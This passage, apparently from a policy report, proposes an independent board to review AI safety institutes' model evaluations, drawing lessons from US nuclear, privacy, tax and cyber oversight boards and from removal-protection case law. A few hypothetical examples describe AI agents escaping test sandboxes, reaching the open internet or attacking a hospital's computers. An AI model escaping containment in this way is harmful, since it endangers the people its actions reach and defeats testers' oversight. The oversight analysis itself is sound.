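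The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. A later commission could reverse it, but Congress may make the narrower role harder to undo. In November the House passed H.R. 9613, which would change the committee's role in law (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, said the bill would direct the committee to new, safety-significant reactor design issues that it had not already dealt with (House Energy Subcommittee, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*). The Senate has not yet voted on the bill.

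### The complaint about delay

Douglas Weaver, a commissioner who has also worked on the NRC's staff and in the industry, told the June meeting that people used to see the committee's review as "running the gauntlet". The review came at the end of the process, so any time it took delayed the licence. Members also went through applications chapter by chapter, so the company and the staff had to prepare for more meetings.

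The committee's best reply is that it could fix most of this by starting earlier. It now begins its review when the NRC accepts an application, and works alongside the staff. Members can raise serious problems while there is still time to solve them, and they finished reviewing a proposed reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee after only one or two meetings. Poor applications also cause delay. In a 2026 letter on the lessons of its recent reviews, the committee reported that companies' applications varied widely in technical detail, and that complete applications were the key to faster reviews.

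Even people who want a faster process do not want to abolish the committee. In *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*, Maria Korsnick, who leads the industry's trade association, called it "a needed body". Jeffrey Merrifield, a former commissioner, recalled asking it for a second opinion on difficult technical issues. He had taken part in a study that interviewed more than 35 people, including former commissioners and senior staff. He thought the committee could become more efficient without losing its independence.

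It is harder to know whether the faster process is as good at finding faults. Halnon told the commissioners that the committee had tried to develop performance indicators but found the reviews too different from one another. He also warned them not to read too much into the committee's falling number of meetings, because it had recently finished several large pieces of work. Petti worried that deadlines would also affect the staff. An 18-month clock starts once they accept an application, and he feared they would feel pressure to accept applications that were not ready.

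An AI board could avoid most of the delay problem by reviewing a sample of finished evaluations, rather than every evaluation before the institute publishes it or passes it to a developer. Testers may have only days or weeks with a model before its release, so even a short review could make their findings too late to use. The board would give up the chance to correct a mistake before release, but could still stop the institute from repeating it.

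### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear engineers have had decades to agree on what a safe reactor must do. When the committee objected to Terrestrial's criteria, it could cite a draft industry standard for molten salt reactors and what engineers had learned from other designs. AI testers have fewer accepted standards, and many of their methods are only a few years old. If a board criticised an institute for giving a model too few attempts at a task, the institute could fairly reply that experts had not agreed on the right number.

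The nuclear committee faces a milder version of this problem with new designs. Petti described an established company that checked its computer model of a reactor against 100 or 200 benchmark cases, with every result within two percent. Another company, with a newer design, had about three and a half benchmark cases.

The committee can also draw on many experts outside the companies it deals with. American national laboratories and universities have studied reactors for generations, and specialists from Argonne National Laboratory gave members extra training before they reviewed a reactor cooled by liquid metal. In AI, developers employ many of the leading experts, and expertise becomes outdated faster. A reactor experiment from the 1960s was still useful evidence in 2025, but reviewers may learn little about a new AI model from a test of one released a year earlier.

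The NRC's legal powers help the committee too. A company that wants a licence has to satisfy the NRC's staff, so it has a strong reason to answer the committee's questions. Developers that share models voluntarily would not have that reason to answer a review board's questions.

Petti's approach to the company with few benchmarks would still be useful in AI. He wanted the NRC staff to work out how much harm an error in the company's calculations could do, and how much safety margin the design had to absorb it. He did not think the NRC should reject a design only because the evidence was thin. An AI board could treat an institute's results the same way. If a model fell just short of giving useful help with a biological weapon, a small flaw in the test could have hidden a real danger, and the board should examine that test closely. If the model failed at even the simplest steps, the same flaw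 would matter much less.

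## American boards that lost their members or were dissolved

The nuclear committee lost some of its duties in 2026 but still has members. Three other American oversight boards ran short of members or lost them all. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of the four serving members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. The IRS Oversight Board, which Congress created in 1998 to oversee the tax agency, had stopped work by 2015 because nobody filled its empty seats. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025, during an inquiry.

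Congress wrote the privacy and tax boards into law, while the cyber board was based on an executive order, an instruction from the president to federal agencies. Those laws preserved the two boards' powers but did not keep anyone in office. In June 2026 the Supreme Court also limited Congress's power to protect board members from dismissal.

### The privacy board's powers and work

Congress set up the privacy board in 2004 inside the president's office, then made it an independent agency within the executive branch in 2007. It has a full-time chair and four part-time members. According to Reason, the president appoints them to staggered six-year terms and the Senate confirms them. No more than three members can belong to the same party, and the board needs a quorum of three to act.

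The board may read any executive agency's files, including classified ones, and interview its officials. If it wants documents from a private company, it has to ask the attorney general to issue a subpoena. It reports to the president and Congress and publishes as much as secrecy allows, but it can't order an agency to do anything. Of the American bodies described so far, it is the closest to a review board for an AI safety institute.

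The board's best-known report came out in January 2014, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. A majority of the board concluded that the programme lacked a sound legal basis. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. The board was not solely responsible, since courts and a separate presidential panel had also criticised the programme, but it had checked the government's claims of success against secret files that few other critics could see.

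The board has also reviewed Section 702, a law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. This includes their communications with Americans. In 2023 the board's three Democrats recommended requiring court approval to search the material for information about Americans, and its two Republicans disagreed. Congress renewed the law the next year without that requirement.

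Section 702 came up for renewal again in April 2026, and this time the board's staff wrote the report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a blog post by a supporter of renewal, says the staff found that the FBI's searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, with 98.5 percent following the rules. The staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to run proper searches. The report gave Congress useful evidence but lacked the authority of a vote by Senate-confirmed members. In 2023, members of Congress could read both sides of the argument over court approval and see who held each view.

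The board had run short of members before. It had none from 2008 until 2012, because presidents were slow to nominate people and the Senate was slow to confirm them. In 2017, when Section 702 was up for renewal, POGO's *Key Government Privacy Watchdog Muzzled During Surveillance Debate* called the board "effectively muzzled". It lacked a quorum again from 2021 to 2022.

### The removals and the lawsuit

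In January 2025, Trump removed three Democrats, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the removal orders did not accuse them of wrongdoing. One seat was already vacant, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. Without a quorum, the board could not take on new projects, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*.

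Williams insisted that the board was still "open for business". In Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers*, she said its staff had produced recommendations about the CIA during the previous gap. Her example shows that experienced staff can finish some work without a quorum. But they would find it harder to start an inquiry that the White House disliked, because no members could authorise it or defend them.

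Felten and LeBlanc sued in February 2025. Their *Complaint* (2025) argued that members could not give Congress candid advice if they feared dismissal for criticising the executive branch. A district court agreed in May. The judge reasoned that dismissal at will would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (quoted in National Law Review).

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling on 1 July. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), it held that the government was likely to win because the board's statute does not expressly limit the president's power to remove members. Courts have occasionally read such a limit into a law that lacked one, but only for bodies that decide legal cases, and the privacy board only analyses and advises. The members also argued that their removal would leave the board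 without a quorum. The court replied that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other boards and had still let the president keep removed members out while their cases continued.

The main dispute is over what Congress meant in 2007, when it rewrote the 2004 statute and dropped the words stating that members served at the president's pleasure. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the members' lawyer relied on that deletion, and on the board's move out of the president's office, before an appeals panel in November 2026. The Justice Department thinks it implausible that Congress created a removal restriction in that rewrite, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Both readings are reasonable, and Congress could have prevented the dispute by adding a sentence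 on whether the president could remove members at will.

The appeal was on hold for months until the Supreme Court decided a related case, while the members' terms kept running. LeBlanc's term ends in January 2028, according to the district court's *Order*, so he had already lost more than half of his remaining time when the panel heard the case. Even if he wins, he could have little time left to serve.

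### The tax board that nobody abolished

Congress created the IRS Oversight Board in the Internal Revenue Service Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, after hearings about poor management and mistreatment of taxpayers. The act gave it nine members: the treasury secretary, the head of the IRS, a representative of the agency's employees and six people from private life with experience in fields such as management, technology and tax law. The president appointed the employee representative and the six private members with the Senate's consent. The first of these appointees took office in September 2000.

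This board had more power than a review board would. It approved the IRS's strategic plans, reviewed its senior appointments and recommended candidates to lead it. It also approved a budget request for the agency, which the president had to send to Congress unchanged alongside the administration's own. Congress could see how much money the board thought the agency needed, even when the White House wanted to spend less. An AI safety institute could benefit from a similar rule, though a board that sets a budget may become less willing to criticise how the institute spends it.

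The board reviewed the IRS's troubled effort to replace its computer systems. Every year it also surveyed taxpayers' attitudes and reported on electronic filing. Congress had wanted 80 percent of returns filed electronically by 2007, and the IRS reached that level for individual returns about five years late. The reports publicized the delay, but it is hard to know whether they shortened it, because tax software and faster refunds also encouraged people to file online.

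The law barred the board from individual audits and denied it access to tax returns. This protected taxpayers' privacy and kept political appointees out of their cases, but left the board little chance of spotting unfair treatment in the files. In May 2013 an inspector general, not the board, revealed that the IRS had picked out applications for tax exemption by names such as "Tea Party". A board for an AI safety institute would face the same difficulty if it could not read test transcripts.

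The board needed five members for a quorum. The treasury secretary and the head of the IRS held their seats automatically, so it needed at least three of the seven appointees. By 2015 it had too few and had suspended operations. The law set no deadline for filling a vacant seat and provided no other way to fill one. Congress had not repealed the board's section of the tax code, and no president had announced that the board should close.

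Removal protection, a rule that an office holder can be dismissed only for stated causes, would not have saved this board. The 1998 act expressly let the president remove the appointed members at will, but it was vacancies that stopped the board from operating. Its absence caused less alarm than a sudden dismissal would have, partly because an inspector general and a taxpayer advocate were still examining the IRS.

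### The cyber board and the Microsoft inquiry

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and it began work in February 2022. It brought together federal officials and private security experts to establish how major cyberattacks had happened. The secretary of homeland security appointed its private members and could choose what it investigated. The board had no power to demand documents from companies.

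Its third report, published in April 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft the previous year. The accounts belonged to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge credentials for the accounts. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

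The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that the company had published a probable explanation of how the key was stolen and later realised that it had no evidence for part of it. Microsoft took months to correct the public record, doing so in March 2024 after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Anyone relying on the company's account in the meantime would have been misled. This is a good argument for having an outsider examine incidents like the 2026 one at Britain's AISI.

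Microsoft had cooperated voluntarily. In June 2024 its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board got these results without a subpoena, but Microsoft sold a great deal of software to the government and could not risk looking obstructive. A smaller developer, or one in a worse dispute with Washington, might have refused.

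Executives from technology companies sat on the board. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, stepped aside from the Microsoft inquiry because the two companies compete. The board's independence from the government was also limited. Biden's order required it to begin with the Russian SolarWinds hack, which reached several federal agencies, but it studied a flaw in widely used software instead. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the board never carried out the SolarWinds review. Outsiders have little means of enforcing a duty set by executive order when the administration decides to do something else.

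Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to make the board permanent and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not act. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the department's acting secretary ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including this board, and said the aim was to stop the misuse of resources. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. The inquiry stopped before it produced a report.

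### What the law protected

The table compares what each board's legal basis preserved and what it left exposed.

| Board | How it stopped working | What the law preserved | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | The president removed three members, leaving one | The agency, its staff and its right to see files | The members, because the statute does not mention removal |
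| IRS Oversight Board | Vacancies left it without a quorum | Its seats and powers, on paper | Its ability to act, because nobody had to fill the seats |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | A department ended every membership | Nothing that Congress would have had to repeal | The members, the open inquiry and the board itself |

The privacy board's statute provided protections that the table does not show. Congress had given the agency a right to the files, so its staff could still study classified programmes in 2026. The statute also gave the removed members legal grounds to sue, and the cyber board's members had no comparable claim. A statute makes a board easier to revive, but a president who dislikes its work can leave it without a quorum, which has much the same effect as dissolving it.

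Other statutory bodies have lost their members in the same way as the privacy board. *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?* (Blacksberg, 2026) discusses Trump's removal of every member of a bipartisan commission that helps states run elections. PYMNTS reports that Trump also fired the whole National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation.

### Senator Markey's investigation board

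In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, which would give a new board much of the cyber board's old job, this time by statute. According to ExecutiveGov, the new board would have five members and no regulatory powers, but it could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings and recommendations after each investigation.

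The board would investigate major incidents in the government's civilian computer systems and in private ones, particularly those that support critical infrastructure such as power and water. It would also examine near-misses and run a voluntary system for reporting them anonymously. Aviation uses similar reporting because pilots and mechanics see many errors that never cause a crash. In AI testing, an engineer might report that an agent reached the open internet by mistake but did no harm before somebody shut it down.

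The bill would also have the board investigate failures in oversight, coordination and incident response. If an AI agent escaped from a CAISI test and attacked a hospital's computers, the board could probably investigate what CAISI had done wrong. But it would have no regular duty to assess CAISI's tests. If CAISI declared a model harmless because its biology test was too easy, there might be no cyber incident to trigger an investigation, even though that mistake could be more dangerous than the escape.

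Subpoena power would help most when a company had something to hide. In the Microsoft inquiry, the cyber board eventually got answers by asking repeatedly, whereas Markey's board could demand internal emails at the start. But a company could refuse to comply and force the government to go to court, which would delay the inquiry, and the board might then depend on the Justice Department to argue the case.

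### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A 1914 statute allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

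The Court held that the restriction was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in court. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction and that Congress had relied on when it created other independent commissions.

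The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power, but in a part of the opinion that five justices joined, it noted that some bodies Congress creates may have none. It cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 ruling on a campaign finance commission, which contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature" that may simply help Congress legislate. The opinion also states that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions, though it may not "foist" them on the president.

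The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other questions the Court left open, including whether Congress can still restrict the firing of "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. The Court had twice allowed such restrictions for some inferior officers. The question would matter if the commerce secretary appointed the members of a board that reviewed CAISI. According to the D.C. Circuit, the privacy board's members are not inferior officers, because they answer only to the president.

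The Court treated the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, separately. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, it let Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service says the decision upheld the governors' removal protection because of the bank's distinctive history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case before dismissing her. Either way, a new AI board could hardly claim to follow the tradition of the country's first national banks.

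### The arguments over presidential control

The majority's main argument is that voters choose one president, who cannot answer for how officials carry out the law without the power to dismiss them. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that sharing executive power among several people tends to "conceal faults and destroy responsibility". He also relied on the first Congress, which in 1789 created the first departments on the understanding that the president could remove their heads.

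The argument has some force even for a board that cannot give orders. A reviewer with access to the country's most sensitive secrets could leak them, pursue a political grudge or waste the time of the people running a vital programme. If the president could not remove that person, voters would have no obvious way to correct the mistake. Allowing dismissal for misconduct would deal with a leak, but perhaps not with poor judgement.

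Justice Sotomayor replied, in a dissent joined by two other justices, that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. Congress gave them broad powers partly because no president could control them completely, and the ruling ends their independence but leaves those powers in place. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, shared some of that concern and pointed out that a president could now use several agencies together against a disfavoured business.

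The responsibility argument is weakest when applied to a review board. The FTC can fine a company, so voters need to know whom to blame if it does so unfairly. The privacy board can only tell voters what the government has done. If it reports that a surveillance programme doesn't work, the president can still continue the programme, and voters are better able to judge that choice. Hamilton worried about faults that nobody could trace to one person, and a review board helps to trace them.

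### What the ruling means for a new board

A board that only examined CAISI's work and reported on it would have a better case for removal protection than the FTC had, because it would make no rules for developers, decide no cases and bring no lawsuits. The three dissenting justices would have let Congress protect even FTC commissioners. If they took the same view of a review board, protecting its members would take only two more votes. The five justices who joined the passage on investigative powers left themselves room to agree.

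That is a reasonable hope, but no court has yet upheld such protection for a review board since the ruling. The government could argue that checking whether federal employees do their jobs well is part of running the executive branch. The D.C. Circuit's 2025 order supports this argument, because it treated the privacy board's members as executive officials although they only analyse and advise. The court's pending decision may not settle the constitutional question. If the judges find that the privacy board's statute never limited removal, they will not need to decide whether it constitutionally could have.

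Congress could strengthen its position by making the board part of the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office. The board would then more clearly be helping Congress do its own work. But it might have more trouble getting documents, since an administration could present a dispute over them as a fight between Congress and the president. A board inside the Commerce Department would have easier access to the files but would be easier for the president or the secretary to control.

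If Congress let the same board license auditors or penalise developers that withheld models, the board would be much more like the FTC, and its members would probably lose any removal protection. Subpoenas are harder to classify because congressional committees issue them to gather information, but the Supreme Court regards the discretion to sue on the government's behalf as a central part of executive power. A board could perhaps demand evidence itself and let the Justice Department decide whether to go to court, but an administration could then protect a company by declining to enforce the demand.

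Any protection against removal needs explicit wording in the statute. In the past, presidents often treated members of independent bodies as protected even when the statute did not say so. Gorsuch gives the example of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose law has no removal clause. After the privacy board case, drafters of a new law should not rely on that custom. Including a clause would carry little risk, because the Court has usually struck out only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of the agency's law in force.

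The ruling does not bind other countries. Canada's intelligence reviewers hold office during good behaviour, and Britain's Parliament could give a board for AISI similar protection.

### Quorum as a point of failure

A quorum rule stops one or two members from publishing a report in the name of a board that never agreed to it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum rules to limit a president's control of an agency, because the Senate could prevent the agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees.

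This would be a useful check on an agency that imposes rules or penalties, since people may prefer that the agency do nothing rather than act for one party. But a president with something to hide would want a review board that does nothing. If the Senate rejected a weak nominee, it could make matters worse, because the seat would stay empty.

The effect of losing a quorum also depends on what staff may do without the board. The National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. National Law Review's *NLRB Has a Quorum* (2026) reports that the board regained one almost a year later, when two new members took office. Until then, regional offices continued to investigate complaints and hold workplace elections, but the board could not issue final decisions.

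A board for an AI safety institute could similarly let its staff finish reviews that members had already approved and keep reading test records while seats were empty. The law would need to state whether staff could also publish the results. If they could not, a president could delay a damaging report by dismissing enough members before the board voted on it.

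## Choosing a board's members, powers and reporting duties

Legislatures in Australia, Canada and the United States have created six boards that do work similar to reviewing an AI safety institute. The table compares them on the points a new law would have to settle.

| Board | Who appoints | Who can remove | Access to information | Who receives reports | Duty to respond | Budget and staff | What became of it |
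|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Regulator Assessment Authority (Australia) | Minister | Minister, for listed causes | Both agencies' documents and answers | Minister, who must table regular reviews | None | Treasury lends staff | All members resigned in 2023; no review since |
| National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (Canada) | Cabinet, after the prime minister consults party leaders | Nobody at will; members serve during good behaviour | Everything departments hold except cabinet confidences | Ministers; Parliament gets yearly and special reports | None, though departments reply | Own secretariat; cabinet appoints its director | Working, but often waits for files |
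| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (US) | Nuclear commissioners | Statute does not say | Applications and staff evaluations, including trade secrets | Commissioners or senior staff; letters are public | 90 days for proposed rules, until February 2027 | Part of the nuclear agency | Working, but losing duties |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | President, with Senate consent | Statute does not say; the president removed three members | Any executive agency's files | President and Congress | None | Own staff; Congress votes the money | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |
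| Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (US) | NIST's director | Probably the director | No legal right | Commerce secretary, then Congress | None, though NIST replies | NIST supplies staff | Working, but gives only general advice on AI |
| IRS Oversight Board (US) | President, with Senate consent, for most seats | President, at will | No tax returns | President and Congress | None | Approved the tax agency's budget request | Lost its quorum by 2015 |

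Six cases are too few to prove which rule matters most. NIST's visiting committee still meets despite having almost no legal protection, perhaps because it causes little trouble. But half of these boards stopped working because they had too few members, so drafters of a new law should consider vacancies carefully.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published guidance on many of these choices. Its *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* is the most relevant, because fiscal institutions such as Britain's OBR publish analysis but cannot give orders. OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) warns that good laws often fail in practice. Of the main factors that national auditors said strengthened their independence, 58 percent were informal, such as trust and professional norms. Much of this evidence is the opinion of auditors,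 who benefit from more autonomy, but it is a reason not to expect too much from a well-drafted act.

### Who chooses the members

A minister can appoint members quickly, and voters can blame the minister for a bad choice. But the minister would be choosing the people who examine the minister's own institute. Governments still usually appoint regulators' boards this way. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) surveyed 48 regulators, mostly in energy, transport, water and communications. The executive appointed the board or head at 29 of them, and the legislature did so at seven.

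The survey's most useful conclusion is that nomination matters more than formal appointment. A few regulators reported that ministers chose nominees privately. Australia's energy regulator had a more open process, in which an independent panel interviewed candidates and then made a recommendation to the minister. In France, the president chose three of the telecommunications regulator's seven members and the heads of the two parliamentary chambers chose two each, so nobody picked a majority. Splitting appointments this way helps less when one party holds all three offices.

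A legislature can choose a board's members in public. In Paraguay, according to OECD/IDI, the Senate proposes a shortlist for the head of the national audit office, and the lower house votes on it in a session broadcast live. But auditors in several countries described party quotas and bargaining over such posts. Requiring a two-thirds vote would force parties to compromise but also let a minority keep a seat empty.

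Scientific academies and professional societies know who is competent, but they might favour their own members, and some academics depend on AI companies for research money or computing power. The best arrangement is probably to have a panel drawn partly from these bodies advertise each seat and make a shortlist, the minister choose from it, and a parliamentary committee approve the choice. In Britain, the chancellor already needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility.

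### Terms, vacancies and removal

Frydenberg appointed all three of the Australian authority's first members for the same five years. Fiona Crosbie later replaced one of them, and her term was also due to end in September 2026 (Griffiths, 2022, *Allens chair joins Financial Regulator Assessment Authority*). All three seats were therefore due to become vacant at about the same time, so one minister could have chosen an entirely new board.

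The European Court of Auditors gave its first members terms of different lengths so that the terms would not all end at once. A board of seven could do the same. If its first members served terms of three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine years, and all later members served seven, exactly one seat would come up each year from the third year. A government that lasted five years could still choose most of the members, so staggered terms slow a takeover of the board but don't prevent it.

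New Zealand's auditor-general serves a single seven-year term. Someone who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please the minister, and seven years is long enough to follow up on recommendations. But an AI board member's technical knowledge might be out of date well before the term ends. Fellowships like the nuclear committee's would help with this.

Members could also stay on after their terms expire until a successor takes over, as commissioners of America's Federal Trade Commission do. This keeps the board working when the government is slow to appoint new members. But the government could then replace a member whose term has expired at any time, and the member might soften a report to delay that. Limiting the extra time to 12 months would reduce the problem.

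Letting members stay on does not help when they resign or the government dismisses them. The Australian act, in the version published by the Federal Register of Legislation, already allowed the minister to fill empty seats with acting members, but did not require it. A stronger rule would give the seat to the panel's first choice if the minister did not choose anyone within 90 days. This would also remove the incentive to delay.

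The act should list the grounds for dismissing a board member and require someone other than the minister to agree that one applies. OECD/IDI found that vague grounds are dangerous even if nobody uses them, because politicians can privately threaten an auditor with dismissal.

### Conflict rules when most experts have worked for AI companies

A board that excluded everyone who had worked for an AI company or the institute might be unable to tell a good test from a bad one.

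Current financial ties are the easiest to deal with. Members should not work for a developer, advise one for money, or take research funding from one. Before joining, they should sell any shares or options in developers and in companies with large stakes in developers. People who leave AI companies often keep shares worth far more than a part-time board would pay them. Anyone who cannot sell should not be a member, but could still answer the board's technical questions.

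Members' past jobs at AI developers are harder to write rules for. A long wait between leaving a developer and joining the board would weaken old loyalties, but testing methods change so fast that the member's knowledge would become outdated. Twelve months seems a reasonable compromise. For three years after leaving the developer, a member should take no part in findings about its models.

Having members with a conflict of interest step aside works only when a decision mainly affects one company. Suppose the board is considering whether the institute should give models more computing power in biology tests. Every developer has an interest in the answer, so a strict rule on stepping aside would exclude the members who know most about it. The law could instead allow at most three of the seven members to have worked for a developer in the past five years. Those members could vote on general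 questions, but a finding would also need the support of most of the other members.

The prospect of future jobs can also influence members. In the OECD survey, 24 regulators restricted the work board members could take after leaving, usually for one or two years, and almost none paid them during that time. Some boards came to consist of people at the end of their careers and civil servants with a job to return to. Such an AI board might have nobody who had recently run an evaluation. Portugal's water regulator barred members, for two years after they left, from contracts with the companies it oversaw, but paid them half their salary. An AI board would probably have to pay more than that, since its members could be giving up much larger salaries.

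The same rules should cover jobs at the institute. Someone who designed its cyber tests last year should not be judging them, and a member who hopes to work there may be too lenient. Members of the Australian authority declare their interests to the minister. Publishing the declarations would let outsiders spot a conflict that the minister ignored.

Ireland, Portugal and Sweden allow foreigners to serve on their fiscal councils, which widens the pool of candidates. An AI board could also appoint foreign academics, though security rules might keep them away from the most sensitive tests.

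### Access and secrecy

Canada's right of access is the best starting point. For an AI board, Parliament should add a right to search the institute's systems directly and a deadline for handing over documents. The law should also cover tests that an intelligence agency runs for the institute. It can exempt cabinet discussions, as Canada's does, as long as officials cannot hide test results by attaching them to a cabinet paper.

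For models on a developer's own servers, the institute could ask the developer to agree to let the board watch or repeat tests. If the developer refuses, the board should be able to report that it could not check the results.

Members will need security clearances, which the government could delay or withdraw to block a critic. The U.S. Code makes clearance a condition of joining the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on releasing secret records. Vetting people before they join is sensible, because members without clearance could not read the files. If the government later withdraws a member's clearance, it should have to give its reasons to a judge or another independent person with access to the secret evidence.

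A developer should have a short period to point out trade secrets in a draft. The board should then decide what to publish, because a developer with a veto could suppress criticism along with trade secrets. This will worry developers, so board members and staff who leak secrets should face criminal penalties, as they do in Australia.

### Reports, replies and interference

A board that reports only to a minister depends on that minister to release its findings. A board should therefore send each report to the minister and the legislature on the same day. A classified version could go to a committee whose members are allowed to read it, and an unclassified version to everyone else. The OECD principles recommend fixing the release dates of major reports in advance, which makes delays easy to notice.

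The institute should see a draft first so it can correct errors. If it disputes a conclusion, the board can print the objection alongside.

Reviews should also be fairly frequent. AFMA complained that a five-year cycle was "out of pace with the rate of change" in finance, and AI changes faster. Australia's original two-year cycle would suit an institute better, with a short check on past recommendations in the year between reviews.

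The institute or its minister should answer each recommendation separately, stating whether they accept it and when they will act, or why they refuse. Sixty days is a realistic deadline, since NIST and the nuclear agency's staff each answered their committees in about that time in 2025. The board should get an answer within days about urgent problems, such as a discovery that test agents can still reach the open internet by accident. But very short deadlines for every recommendation would produce hurried replies with no commitments.

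The board also needs a way to report interference before its next review. Under the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the declassification board must give congressional committees a yearly summary of any refusals to let it see records. Yearly reporting would be too slow for an AI institute's board. If a minister stopped the institute from publishing assessments in June, as the American administration did in 2026, the legislature might not hear from the board until several new models were in use.

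The law could require the board to notify the legislature within five working days if the institute refuses it access, or if the board has good evidence that someone has tried to change a finding. Institute staff would need a confidential way to contact the board. Ministers should have to put their instructions to the institute in writing and send the board a copy, so that it can tell a change of priorities from pressure over a particular result.

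This power has risks. The board could mistake an official's clumsy question about a draft for pressure, and legislators would start to ignore the notices if they came often. Each notice should therefore give only the facts and include the minister's reply, if it arrives by the deadline.

### Money and staff

According to the OECD survey, who decides how much money a regulator gets matters more than whether the money comes from taxes or industry fees. In Latvia, for example, the cabinet set the fees that the utilities regulator relied on, and cut them during the financial crisis. Some ministries also had controlling stakes in companies the regulator oversaw.

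An AI board should have its own line in the national budget, separate from the institute's. Otherwise its members might go easy on the institute to protect a shared budget, or the department could cut the board's funding to pay for more tests. Risk & Regulation's *Are regulators the new men in black* explains that multi-year budgets can protect a body from short-term political reactions to its decisions. In the OECD survey, only the British and French energy regulators were known to negotiate tax funding over three or four years, while sixteen regulators had to ask every year.

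The board should hire its own staff and choose its own director, which Canada's review agency cannot do. Officials on loan are useful for specific tasks, but none should come from the department that runs the institute.

About ten staff would probably be enough for a board that samples the institute's work. With members' pay and outside specialists, it might cost around £2.5 million a year, or 4 percent of AISI's budget. The same board would be too big for CAISI because it would cost about a third of CAISI's $10 million budget. That share is high partly because CAISI is so small. The Future of Life Institute's *US AI Safety Institute codification (FAIIA vs. AIARA)* (2024) estimated that similar bodies typically need 50 to 75 staff to work effectively.

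### The democratic objection

One objection is that a board of experts would not answer to voters, who elect governments to direct public bodies and hold ministers responsible for the results. The board could embarrass a minister, take up the institute's time and draw attention to whatever its members cared about. The protections proposed here strengthen this objection because they weaken the minister's control over who sits on the board, what it costs and when it reports.

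The main reply is that the board would have no decision-making power. Ministers would still set the institute's purpose and ask Parliament for its budget, and they could reject every recommendation as long as they gave reasons. In the OECD's similar division for regulators, elected governments choose the objectives and independent officials make the decisions that carry them out.

Independent reports can also help ministers control the institute. A minister who hears only from its managers may not know that its tests are poor. Voters would know more too, and could judge a minister for ignoring a clear warning.

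This does not fully answer the objection, because choosing what to investigate is a kind of influence. A board could spend two years on a trivial fault in a minister's favourite project and neglect a serious fault elsewhere. Ministers should therefore be able to add subjects to a review, but not remove them. The OECD principles also recommend outside evaluation of fiscal institutions. Outside evaluators should likewise check an AI board's work, perhaps every five years. If they find that the board has become a hindrance, the legislature can change the law.

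### A draft specification

The table sets out a design for a parliamentary system such as Britain's. The last column lists the precedent for each rule that has one. None of these precedents comes from an AI institute.

| Subject | Draft rule | Precedent or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Seven part-time members, no more than three of whom worked for an AI developer in the past five years | Canada's review agency has up to seven; the limit is judgement |
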